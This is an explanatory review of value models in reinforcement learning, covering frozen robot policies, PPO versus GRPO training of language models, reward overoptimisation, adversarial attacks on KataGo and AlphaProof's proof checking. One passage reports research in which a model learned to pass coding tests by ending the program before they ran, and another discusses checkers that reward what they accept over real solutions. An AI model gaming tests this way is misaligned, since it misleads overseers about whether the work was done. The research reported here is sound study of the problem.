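Sometimes designers change the goal but can't retrain the policy, because the data are no longer available or any change would need fresh approval. In *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained*, Hossain, Basher and colleagues (2026) studied whether such a policy can be steered towards the new goal. They trained policies to imitate recorded movements of simulated robots, then froze the policies. The new goals were different weightings of speed, low effort and staying upright. The weights were 1, 0.1 and 0.1 respectively for the "speed" goal, 0.5 each for the "balanced" goal, and 0.1, 1 and 0.1 for the "efficient" goal.

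Their main method doesn't use a value model. It trains a second network to propose actions for a given goal, then combines its proposal with that of the frozen policy:

π_new(a|s) ∝ π(a|s)^α × ρ(a|s,g)^(1−α)

Here ρ is the second network, g is the goal and α is the weight on the original policy. If both outputs are bell curves, the result is a weighted average that favors the narrower curve. Suppose the policy proposes 2 volts and the second network proposes 4. With equal spreads and α = 0.5, the robot applies 3 volts. If the second network's spread is twice the policy's, the robot applies 2.4 volts.

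The table shows the trade-off on HalfCheetah. Each entry gives the estimated return for the new goal, followed by the KL divergence from the original policy.

| Weight on original policy | Speed | Balanced | Efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 5.401 / 0 | 3.324 / 0 | 1.011 / 0 |
| 0.7 | 5.441 / 0.21 | 3.346 / 0.21 | 1.021 / 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 5.454 / 0.40 | 3.353 / 0.40 | 1.024 / 0.43 |
| 0.3 | 5.463 / 0.67 | 3.358 / 0.67 | 1.026 / 0.71 |
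| 0 (goal network only) | 5.478 / 1.95 | 3.366 / 1.94 | 1.029 / 1.84 |

The early steps away from the original policy appear to be the most useful. A weight of 0.7 gives just over half of the largest gain while moving the policy about an eighth as far or less. But the largest gains are under 2%, and they are estimates from a learned value model, which Hossain and colleagues use only as a diagnostic. When they ran the robots in the simulator, the best combined policy did not clearly differ from the unchanged one on any of the three HalfCheetah goals.

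Hossain and colleagues also stopped reporting return gained per unit of KL divergence. Another common formula for combining the policies gives the same average action but a different spread. A robot that always applies the average action behaves identically under both formulas, but the KL divergence differs, so the ratio would be higher for one formula for no practical reason.

In a separate set of tests, a value model did the steering. They trained it on the recorded data to predict the frozen policy's return for any weighting of the three components. At each step, the robot shifts its action up the slope of Q for the new goal:

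a = μ(s) + (σ²/β) ∇ₐQ_g(s, μ(s))

This resembles OPEX, except that the shift is larger where the policy's own spread, σ, is wider. On HalfCheetah, it beat the unchanged policy in the simulator for the balanced and efficient goals, with KL divergences of 0.11 and 0.05. For the speed goal, the KL divergence was much larger, at 1.05, and it didn't beat the unchanged policy.

The results were worse on other robots. The next table averages simulator returns over all three goals and four sets of records from HalfCheetah, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. Two of the value models, CQL and IQL (implicit Q-learning), are designed for learning from records. IQL avoids evaluating unfamiliar actions. Every steered version in the table uses β = 1.

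| What steers the policy | Average return | Beats the unchanged policy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,506.7 | |
| IQL value model | 1,438.4 | 5 of 12 |
| CQL value model | 1,356.3 | 4 of 12 |
| Goal network, equal weights | 1,035.9 | 2 of 12 |
| Ordinary value model | 437.9 | 1 of 12 |

On average, the robots did best on the new goals without steering. Gentler steering helped the ordinary value model, which beat the unchanged policy in three of the 12 cases at β = 3 but still scored more than 100 points lower in seven. Hossain and colleagues attribute the shortfall to slopes that pointed away from the recorded actions. The hopper then fell over, which ended the episode. These were capability failures. The value model had the new goal as an input and directed the robots towards it, but they couldn't stay upright long enough to achieve it.

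Combining the two networks protected the robots from bad guidance. When Hossain and colleagues replaced the goal network with a random one, the robots averaged 86 when they followed it alone and 1,500 with the combined policy, compared with 1,411 for the unchanged policy. A random network's proposals have a wide spread, so they have little influence on the combined policy.

Another experiment tried to make HalfCheetah run backwards, which contradicted the original behaviour. According to the diagnostic value model, every method of steering made the return slightly worse than leaving the policy alone. The goal network had learned from records of a robot running forwards, which probably contained no examples of running backwards.

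## Value models in the training of language models

Researchers disagree about whether a value model is worth the memory and computation it requires when the agent is a language model. Developers initially used PPO with a value model to train language models. Many later dropped the value model, and some have recently brought it back.

When a language model answers a question, the state is the question plus whatever the model has written so far. The action is the next *token* (a word or part of one), which is added to the text to form the new state. The reward is usually zero until the answer ends, when a checker or a reward model scores it. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and there is no discounting, the value of a partial answer is the probability that the model will finish it correctly.

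The dynamics can't change in this setting, because adding a token to a text always has the same effect. New conditions come from unfamiliar questions and changes in the policy, at least until the model uses tools whose responses it can't predict.

### Credit for each token

Suppose a model solves a maths problem a quarter of the time. In one attempt it sets up the right equation, which raises its chance of success to 70%. It then makes an arithmetic slip, which lowers the chance to 10%, and gives a wrong answer. The table treats each part of the attempt as a single action and assumes an accurate value model. The last column shows GRPO, which uses a group average in place of a value model.

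| Part of the answer | Forecast before | Forecast or score after | PPO, λ = 0 | PPO, λ = 1 | GRPO, before rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right equation | 0.25 | 0.70 | +0.45 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Arithmetic slip | 0.70 | 0.10 | −0.60 | −0.70 | −0.25 |
| Wrong answer | 0.10 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.25 |

At λ = 0, PPO encourages the equation and discourages the slip. At λ = 1, where the value model is only a baseline, PPO discourages every part of a failed attempt, the slip most. But the equation would get +0.75 in a successful attempt, and since 70% of attempts that begin with it succeed, its average advantage is +0.45, the same as at λ = 0. GRPO discourages the equation and the slip equally in the failed attempt, like the grasp and the drop in the robot example.

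*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO. For each question, the policy writes a group of answers, and every token in an answer gets the advantage

A = (R − mean score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

If four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each token in the correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73, and each token in the others gets −0.58. If the answers are all correct or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question.

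*DeepSeekMath* gives two reasons for dropping the value model. It is typically about as large as the policy, so it requires a lot of memory and compute, and it is hard to train to be accurate at every token when only the last token is scored. DeepSeek later used GRPO for a much larger model, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Extra sampling offsets some of the savings. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that developers often run GRPO with far more answers per question than other methods use, and *DeepSeekMath* used 64.

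### How well value networks judge half-written answers

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, measured the accuracy of PPO's value network on partial solutions to maths problems. They had the policy finish each partial solution 256 times and used the share of correct answers as its true value. The network's estimate was within 0.05 of this value for at most about 65% of the partial solutions. It often gave high values to partial solutions that rarely led to a correct answer and undervalued promising ones.

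Kazemnejad and colleagues also sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the network gave its highest value to the best one. For most of training, it did little better than the 20% expected by chance. Its errors grew as the solutions got longer. They suggest that the network had memorised early steps, which resemble the training data, and couldn't generalise to the more varied later ones. Value models on Procgen levels showed signs of similar memorisation.

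This network was well trained, though, by the usual measure, *explained variance*, which is the share of the variation in scores that the forecasts account for. Its explained variance was between 0.7 and 0.9. Both findings can be true because a network can do well on this measure just by separating hard questions from easy ones. Suppose the policy solves half of the questions 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. A network that forecasts 0.9 or 0.1 from the question alone has an explained variance of 0.64, even though it gives every possible next step the same forecast.

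Kazemnejad and colleagues' method, VinePPO, keeps PPO but removes the value network. To value a partial solution, it has the policy finish it nine times and averages the scores. This is easy with text because the policy can restart from any point, which a robot in the physical world can't do. VinePPO beat PPO and GRPO on two sets of maths problems. Each VinePPO update took up to twice as long as a PPO update with a seven-billion-parameter model, but VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy in about two-thirds of the time. It also avoided the 112 GB of memory that the value network and its training state needed.

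VinePPO and PPO differed only in how they estimated values, so the improvement came from better estimates. This result is evidence against using a learned network to estimate values, but it supports using value estimates in training.

### Repairing the value model

Two groups at the Chinese technology company ByteDance replied that PPO's value model could be repaired. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, studied models that write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. When they trained such a model with ordinary PPO, its answers became much shorter and its accuracy fell. They traced this to two faults in the value model.

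The first fault arises because developers often start the value model as a copy of the reward model, which has only learned to score finished answers and tends to give incomplete ones low scores. The forecast therefore rises as the answer gets longer, regardless of its content, and each rise looks like an improvement. If the forecast rises by 0.001 per token and λ = 0.95, these rises add about 0.02 to the advantage of an early token but only 0.008 to that of a token ten places from the end. The policy learns to favour early tokens, and its answers get shorter. Yuan and colleagues address this with *value pretraining*, in which they freeze the policy, have it write many answers, and train the value model on the real scores before the policy starts to learn.

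The second fault comes from setting λ to 0.95. A token 100 places before the end then receives only 0.6% of the final score, so the value model learns almost entirely from its own predictions. Yuan and colleagues therefore train the value model with λ = 1 and keep a lower λ for the policy. They call PPO with both fixes VC-PPO.

The methods were compared on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, with a limit on the length of answers. Models trained with ordinary PPO solved 5.6% of the problems, compared with 35.8% for GRPO and 41.9% for VC-PPO. With a higher limit, GRPO reached 38.9% and VC-PPO 48.8%.

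In these tests, VC-PPO solved 41.9% of the problems when the policy's λ was 0.99 but only 29.4% when it was 1. With a λ of 1, the value model served only as a baseline and did worse than GRPO's group average. It did better than the group average with a λ of 0.99, which made its forecasts part of the policy's target. But a λ of 0.99 passes almost none of the final score to a token 1,000 places from the end. The policy learns about such tokens mainly from the value model, so errors in the forecasts can change what the policy learns to do.

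*VAPO* (2025) added five more changes. One sets the policy's λ according to the length l of the answer:

λ = 1 − 1/(0.05 × l)

This gives 0.8 for a 100-token answer and 0.998 for a 10,000-token answer. The ByteDance researchers also removed each of the seven changes, one at a time. All the models in the table started from the same 32-billion-parameter model. DAPO is a refinement of GRPO.

| Method | Score on AIME 2024 (%) |
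|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |
| DeepSeek's model, trained with GRPO | 47 |
| DAPO | 50 |
| VAPO | 60 |
| VAPO without value pretraining | 11 |
| VAPO without a separate λ for the value model | 33 |
| VAPO without adjusting λ to length | 45 |
| VAPO without extra room to raise unlikely tokens | 46 |
| VAPO without equal weight for every token | 53 |
| VAPO without extra imitation of correct answers | 54 |
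| VAPO without several answers per question | 55 |

The three largest drops in score came from removing the changes to value learning, which supports Yuan and colleagues' diagnosis. The ten-point lead over DAPO is weaker evidence for value models in general. VAPO also learns by imitating correct answers, which DAPO doesn't do, and without this its lead is four points. The 2024 competition also had 30 problems, so ten points amount to three problems, though the researchers averaged over 32 attempts at each problem and got similar scores in three training runs.

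### Training recipes in 2026

Published recipes now differ by task. GRPO and its relatives remain common for questions with short, checkable answers, but several 2026 recipes for long tasks use PPO with a value model. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a coding agent, gives three reasons:

- The software that runs the agent often splits one session into several pieces with different beginnings, so there is no natural group of attempts to average.
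- A value model can use information that the policy must not see, such as test results.
- Advantages for each turn let developers penalise one bad tool call without penalising the whole session.

*T1* (2026), on agents that use a computer's command line, uses a value model as large as the policy. In its main run, the value model trained on a full pass through a set of tasks before the policy took its first step. *Odysseus* (2026) trained a model with image input to play a video game over more than 100 turns. On one difficult stretch of the game, PPO improved much more than GRPO and another method without a value model, both of which were unstable. PPO's value model was a convolutional network, an image-processing network that can be far smaller than a language model, so the memory objection doesn't apply to every value model.

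The choice also depends on how much data goes into each update. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) compared PPO and GRPO on simulated control tasks, maths problems and command-line tasks. PPO did better with small batches, and GRPO caught up as the batches grew, though it needed larger batches on long tasks. One would expect this if the value model mainly reduces noise, since a large batch also averages out noise. PPO had an advantage on the language tasks because its value model was trained in advance and was given the reference answer or the grading tests.

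Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *Le Critique*, tested the effect of such extra information separately. In their Sudoku task, the policy fills in one cell per turn. An ordinary value model has to solve much of the puzzle to predict whether a half-filled grid can still be completed correctly. Giving it the solved grid improved both its forecasts and the policy. The informed value model gave the best results in all four comparisons, whereas the ordinary one did worse than the group average on Sudoku and slightly worse than it on a task about predicting what programs do.

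Giving the value model extra information doesn't bias the policy's updates as long as λ = 1 and the information doesn't depend on the token being judged. The solution to the puzzle doesn't depend on that token, but the final score of the answer being evaluated does. A value model given that score would predict it perfectly, and every advantage would be zero. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* lists final rewards among the information its value model can receive, so its developers must prevent this in some other way.

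Venkatraman and colleagues also proposed a baseline called TETHER, which combines the two approaches:

baseline = (1 − ρ) × average score of the other answers + ρ × V

If the other answers average 0.25, the value model forecasts 0.8 and ρ = 0.4, the baseline is 0.47. Training starts at ρ = 0, and after each batch the method moves ρ towards the setting that would have best predicted the scores. TETHER did better than the ordinary value model on all four tasks. It beat the group average on two, matched it on one and did worse on Sudoku. A badly fitted value model early in training may do lasting harm, because the policy learns less from its first updates.

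### Value models for any policy

*V0* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the value model information about the policy as input, so that the value model doesn't need retraining whenever the policy changes. The value model takes 256 questions, each marked with whether the policy answered it correctly, and predicts whether the same policy will solve a new question. When the policy improves, the researchers replace the list of results without changing the value model's parameters. The value model of Raileanu and colleagues similarly took a summary of a robot's policy and surroundings as input.

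Some policies are much stronger than others, so such a value model can predict fairly well from the list alone, without using the new question. Zhang and colleagues added a training term that compares two questions for the same policy, one solved and one not, and penalises the value model unless it ranks the solved one higher. The policy's overall strength is the same for both questions, so it doesn't help with the ranking.

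The value model was tested on questions that were not in its training data. The measure was the probability that it ranked a question the policy could solve above one the policy couldn't. Random guessing would give 0.5.

| Policy | Ordinary value model | V0 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.560 | 0.710 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.512 | 0.689 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.527 | 0.693 |

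The ordinary value model scored close to chance. When the test could include questions from earlier in training, the same kind of model scored between 0.830 and 0.898, so most of its apparent skill came from memorizing questions. V0 also stayed accurate when Zhang and colleagues trained it on early versions of a policy and tested it on later ones, trained it on a weak model and tested it on a stronger one, or moved from ordinary maths problems to harder ones and to general science.

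V0's results are good evidence that a value model can work for changing policies and new kinds of question. But V0 only scores the question before the policy has written anything, so it can't tell a correct equation in an answer from a mistake. It is mainly used to decide how many answers GRPO should sample for each question, and to send each user's question to the cheapest model likely to solve it. The first use improved results on one set of olympiad problems by about 2%. *V0.5* (2026) uses the same model to improve the baseline when there are only a few answers per question, and reports smaller and steadier updates than GRPO's.

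Venkatraman and colleagues suggest pretraining token-level value models on answers from many different policies, so that the models' predictions don't fit only the first policy. They did not test this on language models.

### Steering the answer as the model writes it

In *value-guided decoding*, which is steering applied to text, developers keep the value model after training and use it to choose between possible continuations. A simple version uses the same weighting as Q-guided flow, multiplying the policy's probability for each continuation by exp(V/β), where V is the value of the text with that continuation added. Suppose the policy gives two possible next steps probabilities of 60% and 40%, and their values are 0.3 and 0.7. At β = 0.2, the second step's probability rises from 40% to 83%.

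In *Don't Throw Away Your Value Model!*, Liu and colleagues (2024) used the value model from PPO training to guide a tree search over continuations, and people or automatic judges preferred the resulting text to text generated by the policy alone. In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a value model of 1.5 billion parameters on 2.5 million reasoning attempts to guide a search. The search repeatedly generates several possible next blocks of reasoning and continues from those with the highest values. On competition maths, it made better use of extra computing power than generating many complete answers and choosing the most common one.

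Decoding with a value model depends on ranking continuations from the same point. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that PPO's value network did this with near-chance accuracy, so the method needs a better value model than PPO may produce. Wang and colleagues trained their value model separately, on far more data than usual.

### Optimising a learned score too hard

Any learned score has errors, and a policy trained to raise the score will find some of them. The classic measurement is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Its researchers treated one large reward model as the true judge, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and optimised policies against the small ones. The small model's score kept rising, while the true score rose and then fell. When they simply picked the highest-scoring of many answers, the true score followed

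R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for illustration, the true score peaks at a KL divergence of 4 and is back where it started at 16. Larger reward models, and ones trained on more data, held up for longer.

A value model used only as a baseline can't mislead the policy in this way, but it can when λ is below 1 or when decoding searches for the highest value. The more continuations a search compares, the more often it will find one that the value model overrates. Q-guided steering of robots similarly found overrated actions when it followed the slope of Q at half-formed actions.

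Developers first tried to limit the damage by penalising distance from the original policy. *DeepSeekMath* uses this penalty and also describes retraining the reward model on the policy's latest answers. More recent methods often replace the reward model with a rule, such as checking whether the final answer matches the reference. Yuan and colleagues removed the distance penalty, arguing that a policy can't exploit a rule the way it can exploit a reward model.

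Scoring rules can also have loopholes. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a model that learned during training to pass coding tests by ending the program before all of them had run. No value model caused this behavior, but an accurate one would have reinforced it, because ending the program early did lead to a high score.

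### New questions and old goals

Most comparisons between PPO and GRPO measure how well a policy learns its training task or performs on new questions of the same kind. Venkatraman and colleagues report only scores during training, so their results concern efficiency. The AIME tests use new problems, but Yuan and colleagues trained on problems from earlier years of the same competition.

Kazemnejad and colleagues came closer to measuring generalisation by making a comparison that the Procgen and robot experiments lacked. They compared policies with the same accuracy on the training problems and found that VinePPO's were more accurate than PPO's on new ones. This suggests that better values do more than help the policy fit the training problems, although the new problems were still of a familiar type.

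Yuan and colleagues trained their policies mostly on maths but also tested them on other subjects, where VC-PPO's ten-point lead on AIME disappeared. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GRPO scored 49.4% and VC-PPO 48.8%. On programming problems, GRPO scored 12.6% and VC-PPO 12.8%. A policy can also improve on unfamiliar tests without a value model. After GRPO training on questions from two English maths sets, DeepSeek's model rose from 84.6% to 88.8% on a Chinese set that the training did not include. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO* (2025) lists stronger guarantees for unfamiliar problems as future work.

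Researchers have studied changing environments less than new questions. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains an agent on one attempt per task instead of a group of attempts, and reports that this lets the agent adapt when its environment changes during simulated online learning. The agent receives rewards throughout, so the result doesn't show how a frozen value model would perform.

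None of these experiments tests whether the policy keeps its goal. Yuan and colleagues' checker reads only the final answer, not the reasoning, so the goals "solve the problem" and "write what the checker accepts" lead to the same reward whenever the checker is right. Even a high score on the ordinary AIME therefore can't distinguish between them. A test like the one with the moved coin would use problems whose reference answers are wrong, and would record both what the policy writes and which answer the value model scores higher.

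## Systems in use: Go programs, theorem provers and robots

Systems in use, like the maths tests, need a way to judge success. Go programs use the rules of the game, Google DeepMind's theorem prover AlphaProof uses software that verifies proofs, and a recent robot policy from the company Physical Intelligence relies on people who label each attempt a success or a failure. All three pair a policy with a value model, and they do harder tasks than most agents in laboratory experiments. But most figures come from the developers, and few comparisons change only the value model.

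### How the parts of a Go program train one another

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. DeepMind introduced AlphaZero in 2017, and KataGo is an open-source program built on the same approach. Each has one network with two outputs. The policy output gives a probability for every move, and the value output estimates the chance of winning from the current position.

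The program doesn't simply play the policy's favourite move. It uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of possible continuations. On each pass, or *visit*, the search starts from the current position and repeatedly takes the move with the highest

Q(s,a) + c × π(a|s) × √N / (1 + n)

until it reaches a position it hasn't examined. Here N is the number of visits to position s so far, n is the number of times the search took move a there, Q is the average value it found after that move, and c is a constant. The value output scores the new position, and the search updates the averages along the path.

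Suppose c = 1 and a position has had 100 visits. One move has an average value of 0.60, a probability of 0.7 and 90 visits, for a total of 0.68. Another has an average value of 0.55, a probability of 0.3 and 10 visits, for a total of 0.82. The search tries the second move next because its total is higher, due to its few visits.

Training has four steps, which Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, describe for KataGo:

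1. The program plays games against itself, choosing its moves by search.
2. The policy output learns to match the results of the search.
3. The value output learns to predict which side won.
4. Both outputs guide the searches in the next round of games.

The search usually finds better moves than the policy output alone, so step 2 works much like the greedy update in the policy improvement theorem. The value model also helps choose every move in real games, so it has more direct control than the value models of the CoinRun agents, which influenced only training.

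AlphaZero started from random play, knowing only the rules, and reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). Wu (2019) reports in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* that KataGo, which built on this method, needed about a fiftieth of the computation of comparable methods. It overtook the final version of ELF OpenGo, another strong program, after 19 days of training on fewer than 30 graphics processors.

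The rules determine who won each training game, so the value output learns from real rewards, but only about positions that come up when the program plays itself. If neither side tries a certain strategy, the value output is not trained to evaluate it. This is the "measure mismatch" that Kakade and Langford described, except that an opponent can deliberately steer the game towards positions that were not covered in training.

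### Beating a superhuman program

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the *adversary*, to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary played against this copy and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position, which helped it predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's parameters.

The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers blocked this trick with a fixed rule about when KataGo could pass, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games. They trained another adversary against the protected version. This one gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures it.

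| KataGo's search per move | Games | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

The rule about passing applied in the first two rows but not in the last two. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo at 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, each move takes over an hour on a good home computer. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs, and its training took about 14% as much computation as KataGo's.

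For most of a typical game that KataGo lost to the adversary, its value estimates put its chance of winning above 99%. The estimate then collapsed, in some games after swinging wildly, and often just one move before the adversary captured the ring. The adversary's estimates were less confident and changed much more slowly.

The policy output had the same weakness. Without search, KataGo plays directly from its policy output, and it lost every game. This isn't surprising, since the two outputs share a network and the policy output was trained to imitate searches that relied on the value output. These tests therefore can't show which output caused the weakness. Search didn't remove it, though more search reduced the number of losses and made the estimates in decisive positions more accurate.

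Unlike the CoinRun agents' mistake, KataGo's is a capability failure. Its value output still predicts the right quantity, the chance of winning, but the predictions are badly wrong in these unfamiliar positions.

Other Go programs share the weakness. The adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo without training against either. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the strategy by studying the adversary's games. Without help from a computer, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would normally make a professional unbeatable.

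### How far retraining helped

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way, so the value output could learn from the results of games that these positions decided. By May 2023, the original adversary had lost all 50 games against a new version that used only 32 visits per move. But after more training against the updated program, the adversary used a slightly different ring and won 47% of 400 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move.

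In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. For the first, they spent nine rounds alternating between training an adversary and retraining KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. For the second, they trained a new Go program that used a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks evaluate a group's safety with a local rule that fails for large groups.

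| Program under attack | New attack | Visits per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, final adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

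In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't recapture, because a rule forbids repeating an earlier board position. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network has an input that marks the moves this rule forbids.

All the defended programs in the table still lost to new attacks, but retraining made attacks harder. The separately trained adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. In the nine-round experiment, each retrained program beat the adversary it had just practised against in most games, given at least 16 visits per move. But what the network learned about one ring didn't carry over reliably to new variations, which human players find about equally easy to handle.

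The vision transformer also lost games, which suggests that convolutional networks aren't the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead, because an opponent with identical strength and reasoning does little to make a program explore. They suggest training against a larger and more varied set of attacks, but finding these takes a lot of computation. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as retraining KataGo.

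KataGo's parameters stay fixed during play, so it can lose the same way in the next game. Tseng and colleagues mention defences that keep updating the program while an attacker is learning to beat it, but didn't test any.

### A theorem prover with a reliable checker

AlphaProof keeps learning when it is given a difficult new problem. It writes proofs in Lean, a formal language for mathematics whose software checks every step. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, treat proving as a one-player game. The state is the list of known facts and remaining goals, and an action is a *tactic*, a short command that advances the proof. Each tactic gives a reward of −1, so a shorter proof has a higher return.

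A single network of three billion parameters suggests tactics and estimates the return. As in AlphaZero, a tree search uses both outputs. The search converts an estimated value V into a score between 0 and 1:

Q = 0.99^(−V−1)

A goal that is one tactic from completion has V = −1 and a score of 1. With 11 tactics left, the score is 0.90, and with 101 left it is 0.37.

Some tactics split a goal into several parts, all of which need proofs. If the parts need 5 and 12 tactics, AlphaProof counts the value as −12, not −17. This encourages AlphaProof to split goals into parts of similar difficulty. The search works first on the part that looks hardest, since the whole proof fails if that part can't be proved.

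AlphaProof first learned from code, mathematical text and about 300,000 steps from human proofs. A language model then translated about a million maths problems written in ordinary language into 80 million formal statements, several for each problem. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements and trained on the successes. The policy learned to repeat the tactics in successful proofs, and the value model learned to predict how many steps remained at each point.

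AlphaProof's training leaves out failed attempts, so the value model learns how long a proof takes when AlphaProof finds one but doesn't learn directly from dead ends. This probably makes it too optimistic about goals that can't be proved, although Hubert and colleagues don't report testing this.

### Practising on variants of a problem

For problems that search alone doesn't solve, AlphaProof uses what Hubert and colleagues call test-time reinforcement learning. This form of test-time adaptation changes both the policy and the value model:

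1. A language model writes variants of the problem, such as simpler cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps. Promising variants become the starting point for more, for up to 15 rounds. The result is hundreds of thousands of variants.
2. A copy of AlphaProof tries to prove or disprove the variants and the original problem.
3. Lean checks the attempts, and the copy trains on the successful ones.
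4. The cycle repeats until the copy proves the original problem or runs out of computing time.

An agent has no successful proofs of an unsolved problem to learn from, so it needs the easier variants, which give it real rewards on problems close to the one it can't yet solve. The Go2 robot that adapted with TEMPO had no such rewards and had to rely on old forecasts.

The next table shows the percentage of problems AlphaProof solved with and without this step. A TPU is one of Google's AI chips, and the times are averages per problem. The Olympiad set contains past International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems, and the Putnam set comes from a competition for undergraduates.

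| Method | Computing time | Olympiad | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search alone | 2 TPU minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search alone | 12 TPU hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants | 50 TPU days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants | 500 TPU days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Training on variants gave the best results, but it used 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as the longest search. Increasing the search 360-fold, from 2 minutes to 12 hours, added about 4 percentage points per tenfold increase on both sets. As a rough extrapolation, if that trend continued, a search of 500 TPU days would solve about 56% of the Olympiad problems and 53% of the Putnam problems, only slightly less than training on variants achieved.

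The gains from search might level off well before then, in which case the variants would account for more of the improvement. Hubert and colleagues say that this training often solves problems that more search can't, but the published table doesn't compare the two methods with equal computing time.

The gains also varied by subject. At the largest budget, training on variants raised the share of Olympiad algebra problems solved from 53.1% to 72.6%, but the share of combinatorics problems only from 13.5% to 20.3%. On Putnam geometry, the share fell from 39.5% to 35.0%, according to Hubert and colleagues. That set had only about 20 problems, so one problem could account for most of the drop.

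AlphaProof also attempted the 2024 IMO, after its developers had frozen its main training and settings. It solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest one, after two to three days of training on variants of each problem. Another DeepMind system solved the geometry problem. Two outside mathematicians, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, gave all four solutions full marks, for a combined score of 28 out of 42, which would have earned a silver medal. The marks are independent evidence that the proofs were good, but Hubert and colleagues don't report results for a version without the value model, so the marks don't show that it was responsible.

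### What the proof checker guarantees

An error in AlphaProof's value model can waste computing time or cause the search to miss a good approach, but it can't make a false proof count as correct, because Lean must accept the complete proof. AlphaProof can also abandon a bad line and try another. A Go program has no such protection during a game, because it must commit to a move before it knows the result.

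The developers also had to keep the system from accepting invalid proofs. Lean lets users mark a missing step with a placeholder, and AlphaProof's training environment uses a hidden version of this placeholder to work on one part of a proof at a time. An agent that could use placeholders freely could "prove" anything, so the environment rejects tactics that contain one. A separate final check confirms that the finished proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

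Lean can't check whether the formal statement means the same as the original problem. The translation system correctly translated 60% of 50 IMO problems on its first try. A mistranslation does little harm in training, because AlphaProof can learn from any valid statement. But it matters when somebody wants an answer to a particular question, because AlphaProof gets the same reward for proving the wrong statement. At the IMO, human experts translated the problems by hand to avoid this.

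### Robots that learn from labelled attempts

No software can check a folded shirt as reliably as Lean checks a proof. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, describe how Physical Intelligence used human judgements instead. Their policy is a vision-language-action model that had already learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. Their training method, RECAP, improves it on a particular task:

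1. The robots attempt the task, and people label each attempt a success or a failure. In some attempts, an operator takes over by remote control to correct a mistake.
2. The value model trains on all the data collected for the task so far.
3. The value model estimates the advantage of each recorded action. Actions above a threshold get a "positive" label, and the rest get a "negative" one.
4. The policy learns to imitate all the recorded actions, with the label as an extra input.

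When the robot goes back to work, its input always includes the positive label, so it produces the kind of action that had a high advantage. The value model isn't needed at this point.

The robot receives a reward of −1 for every time step and a large penalty for failure, so the value model mainly forecasts how many steps remain. Suppose a robot is folding a shirt and the forecast is 400 more steps. If the forecast is 320 after another 50 steps, the advantage is −50 − 320 + 400 = +30, because the robot is 30 steps ahead of the original forecast. If it instead drops the shirt during those 50 steps and the forecast rises to 420, the advantage is −50 − 420 + 400 = −70. With a threshold of zero, the movement counts as positive in the first case and negative in the second.

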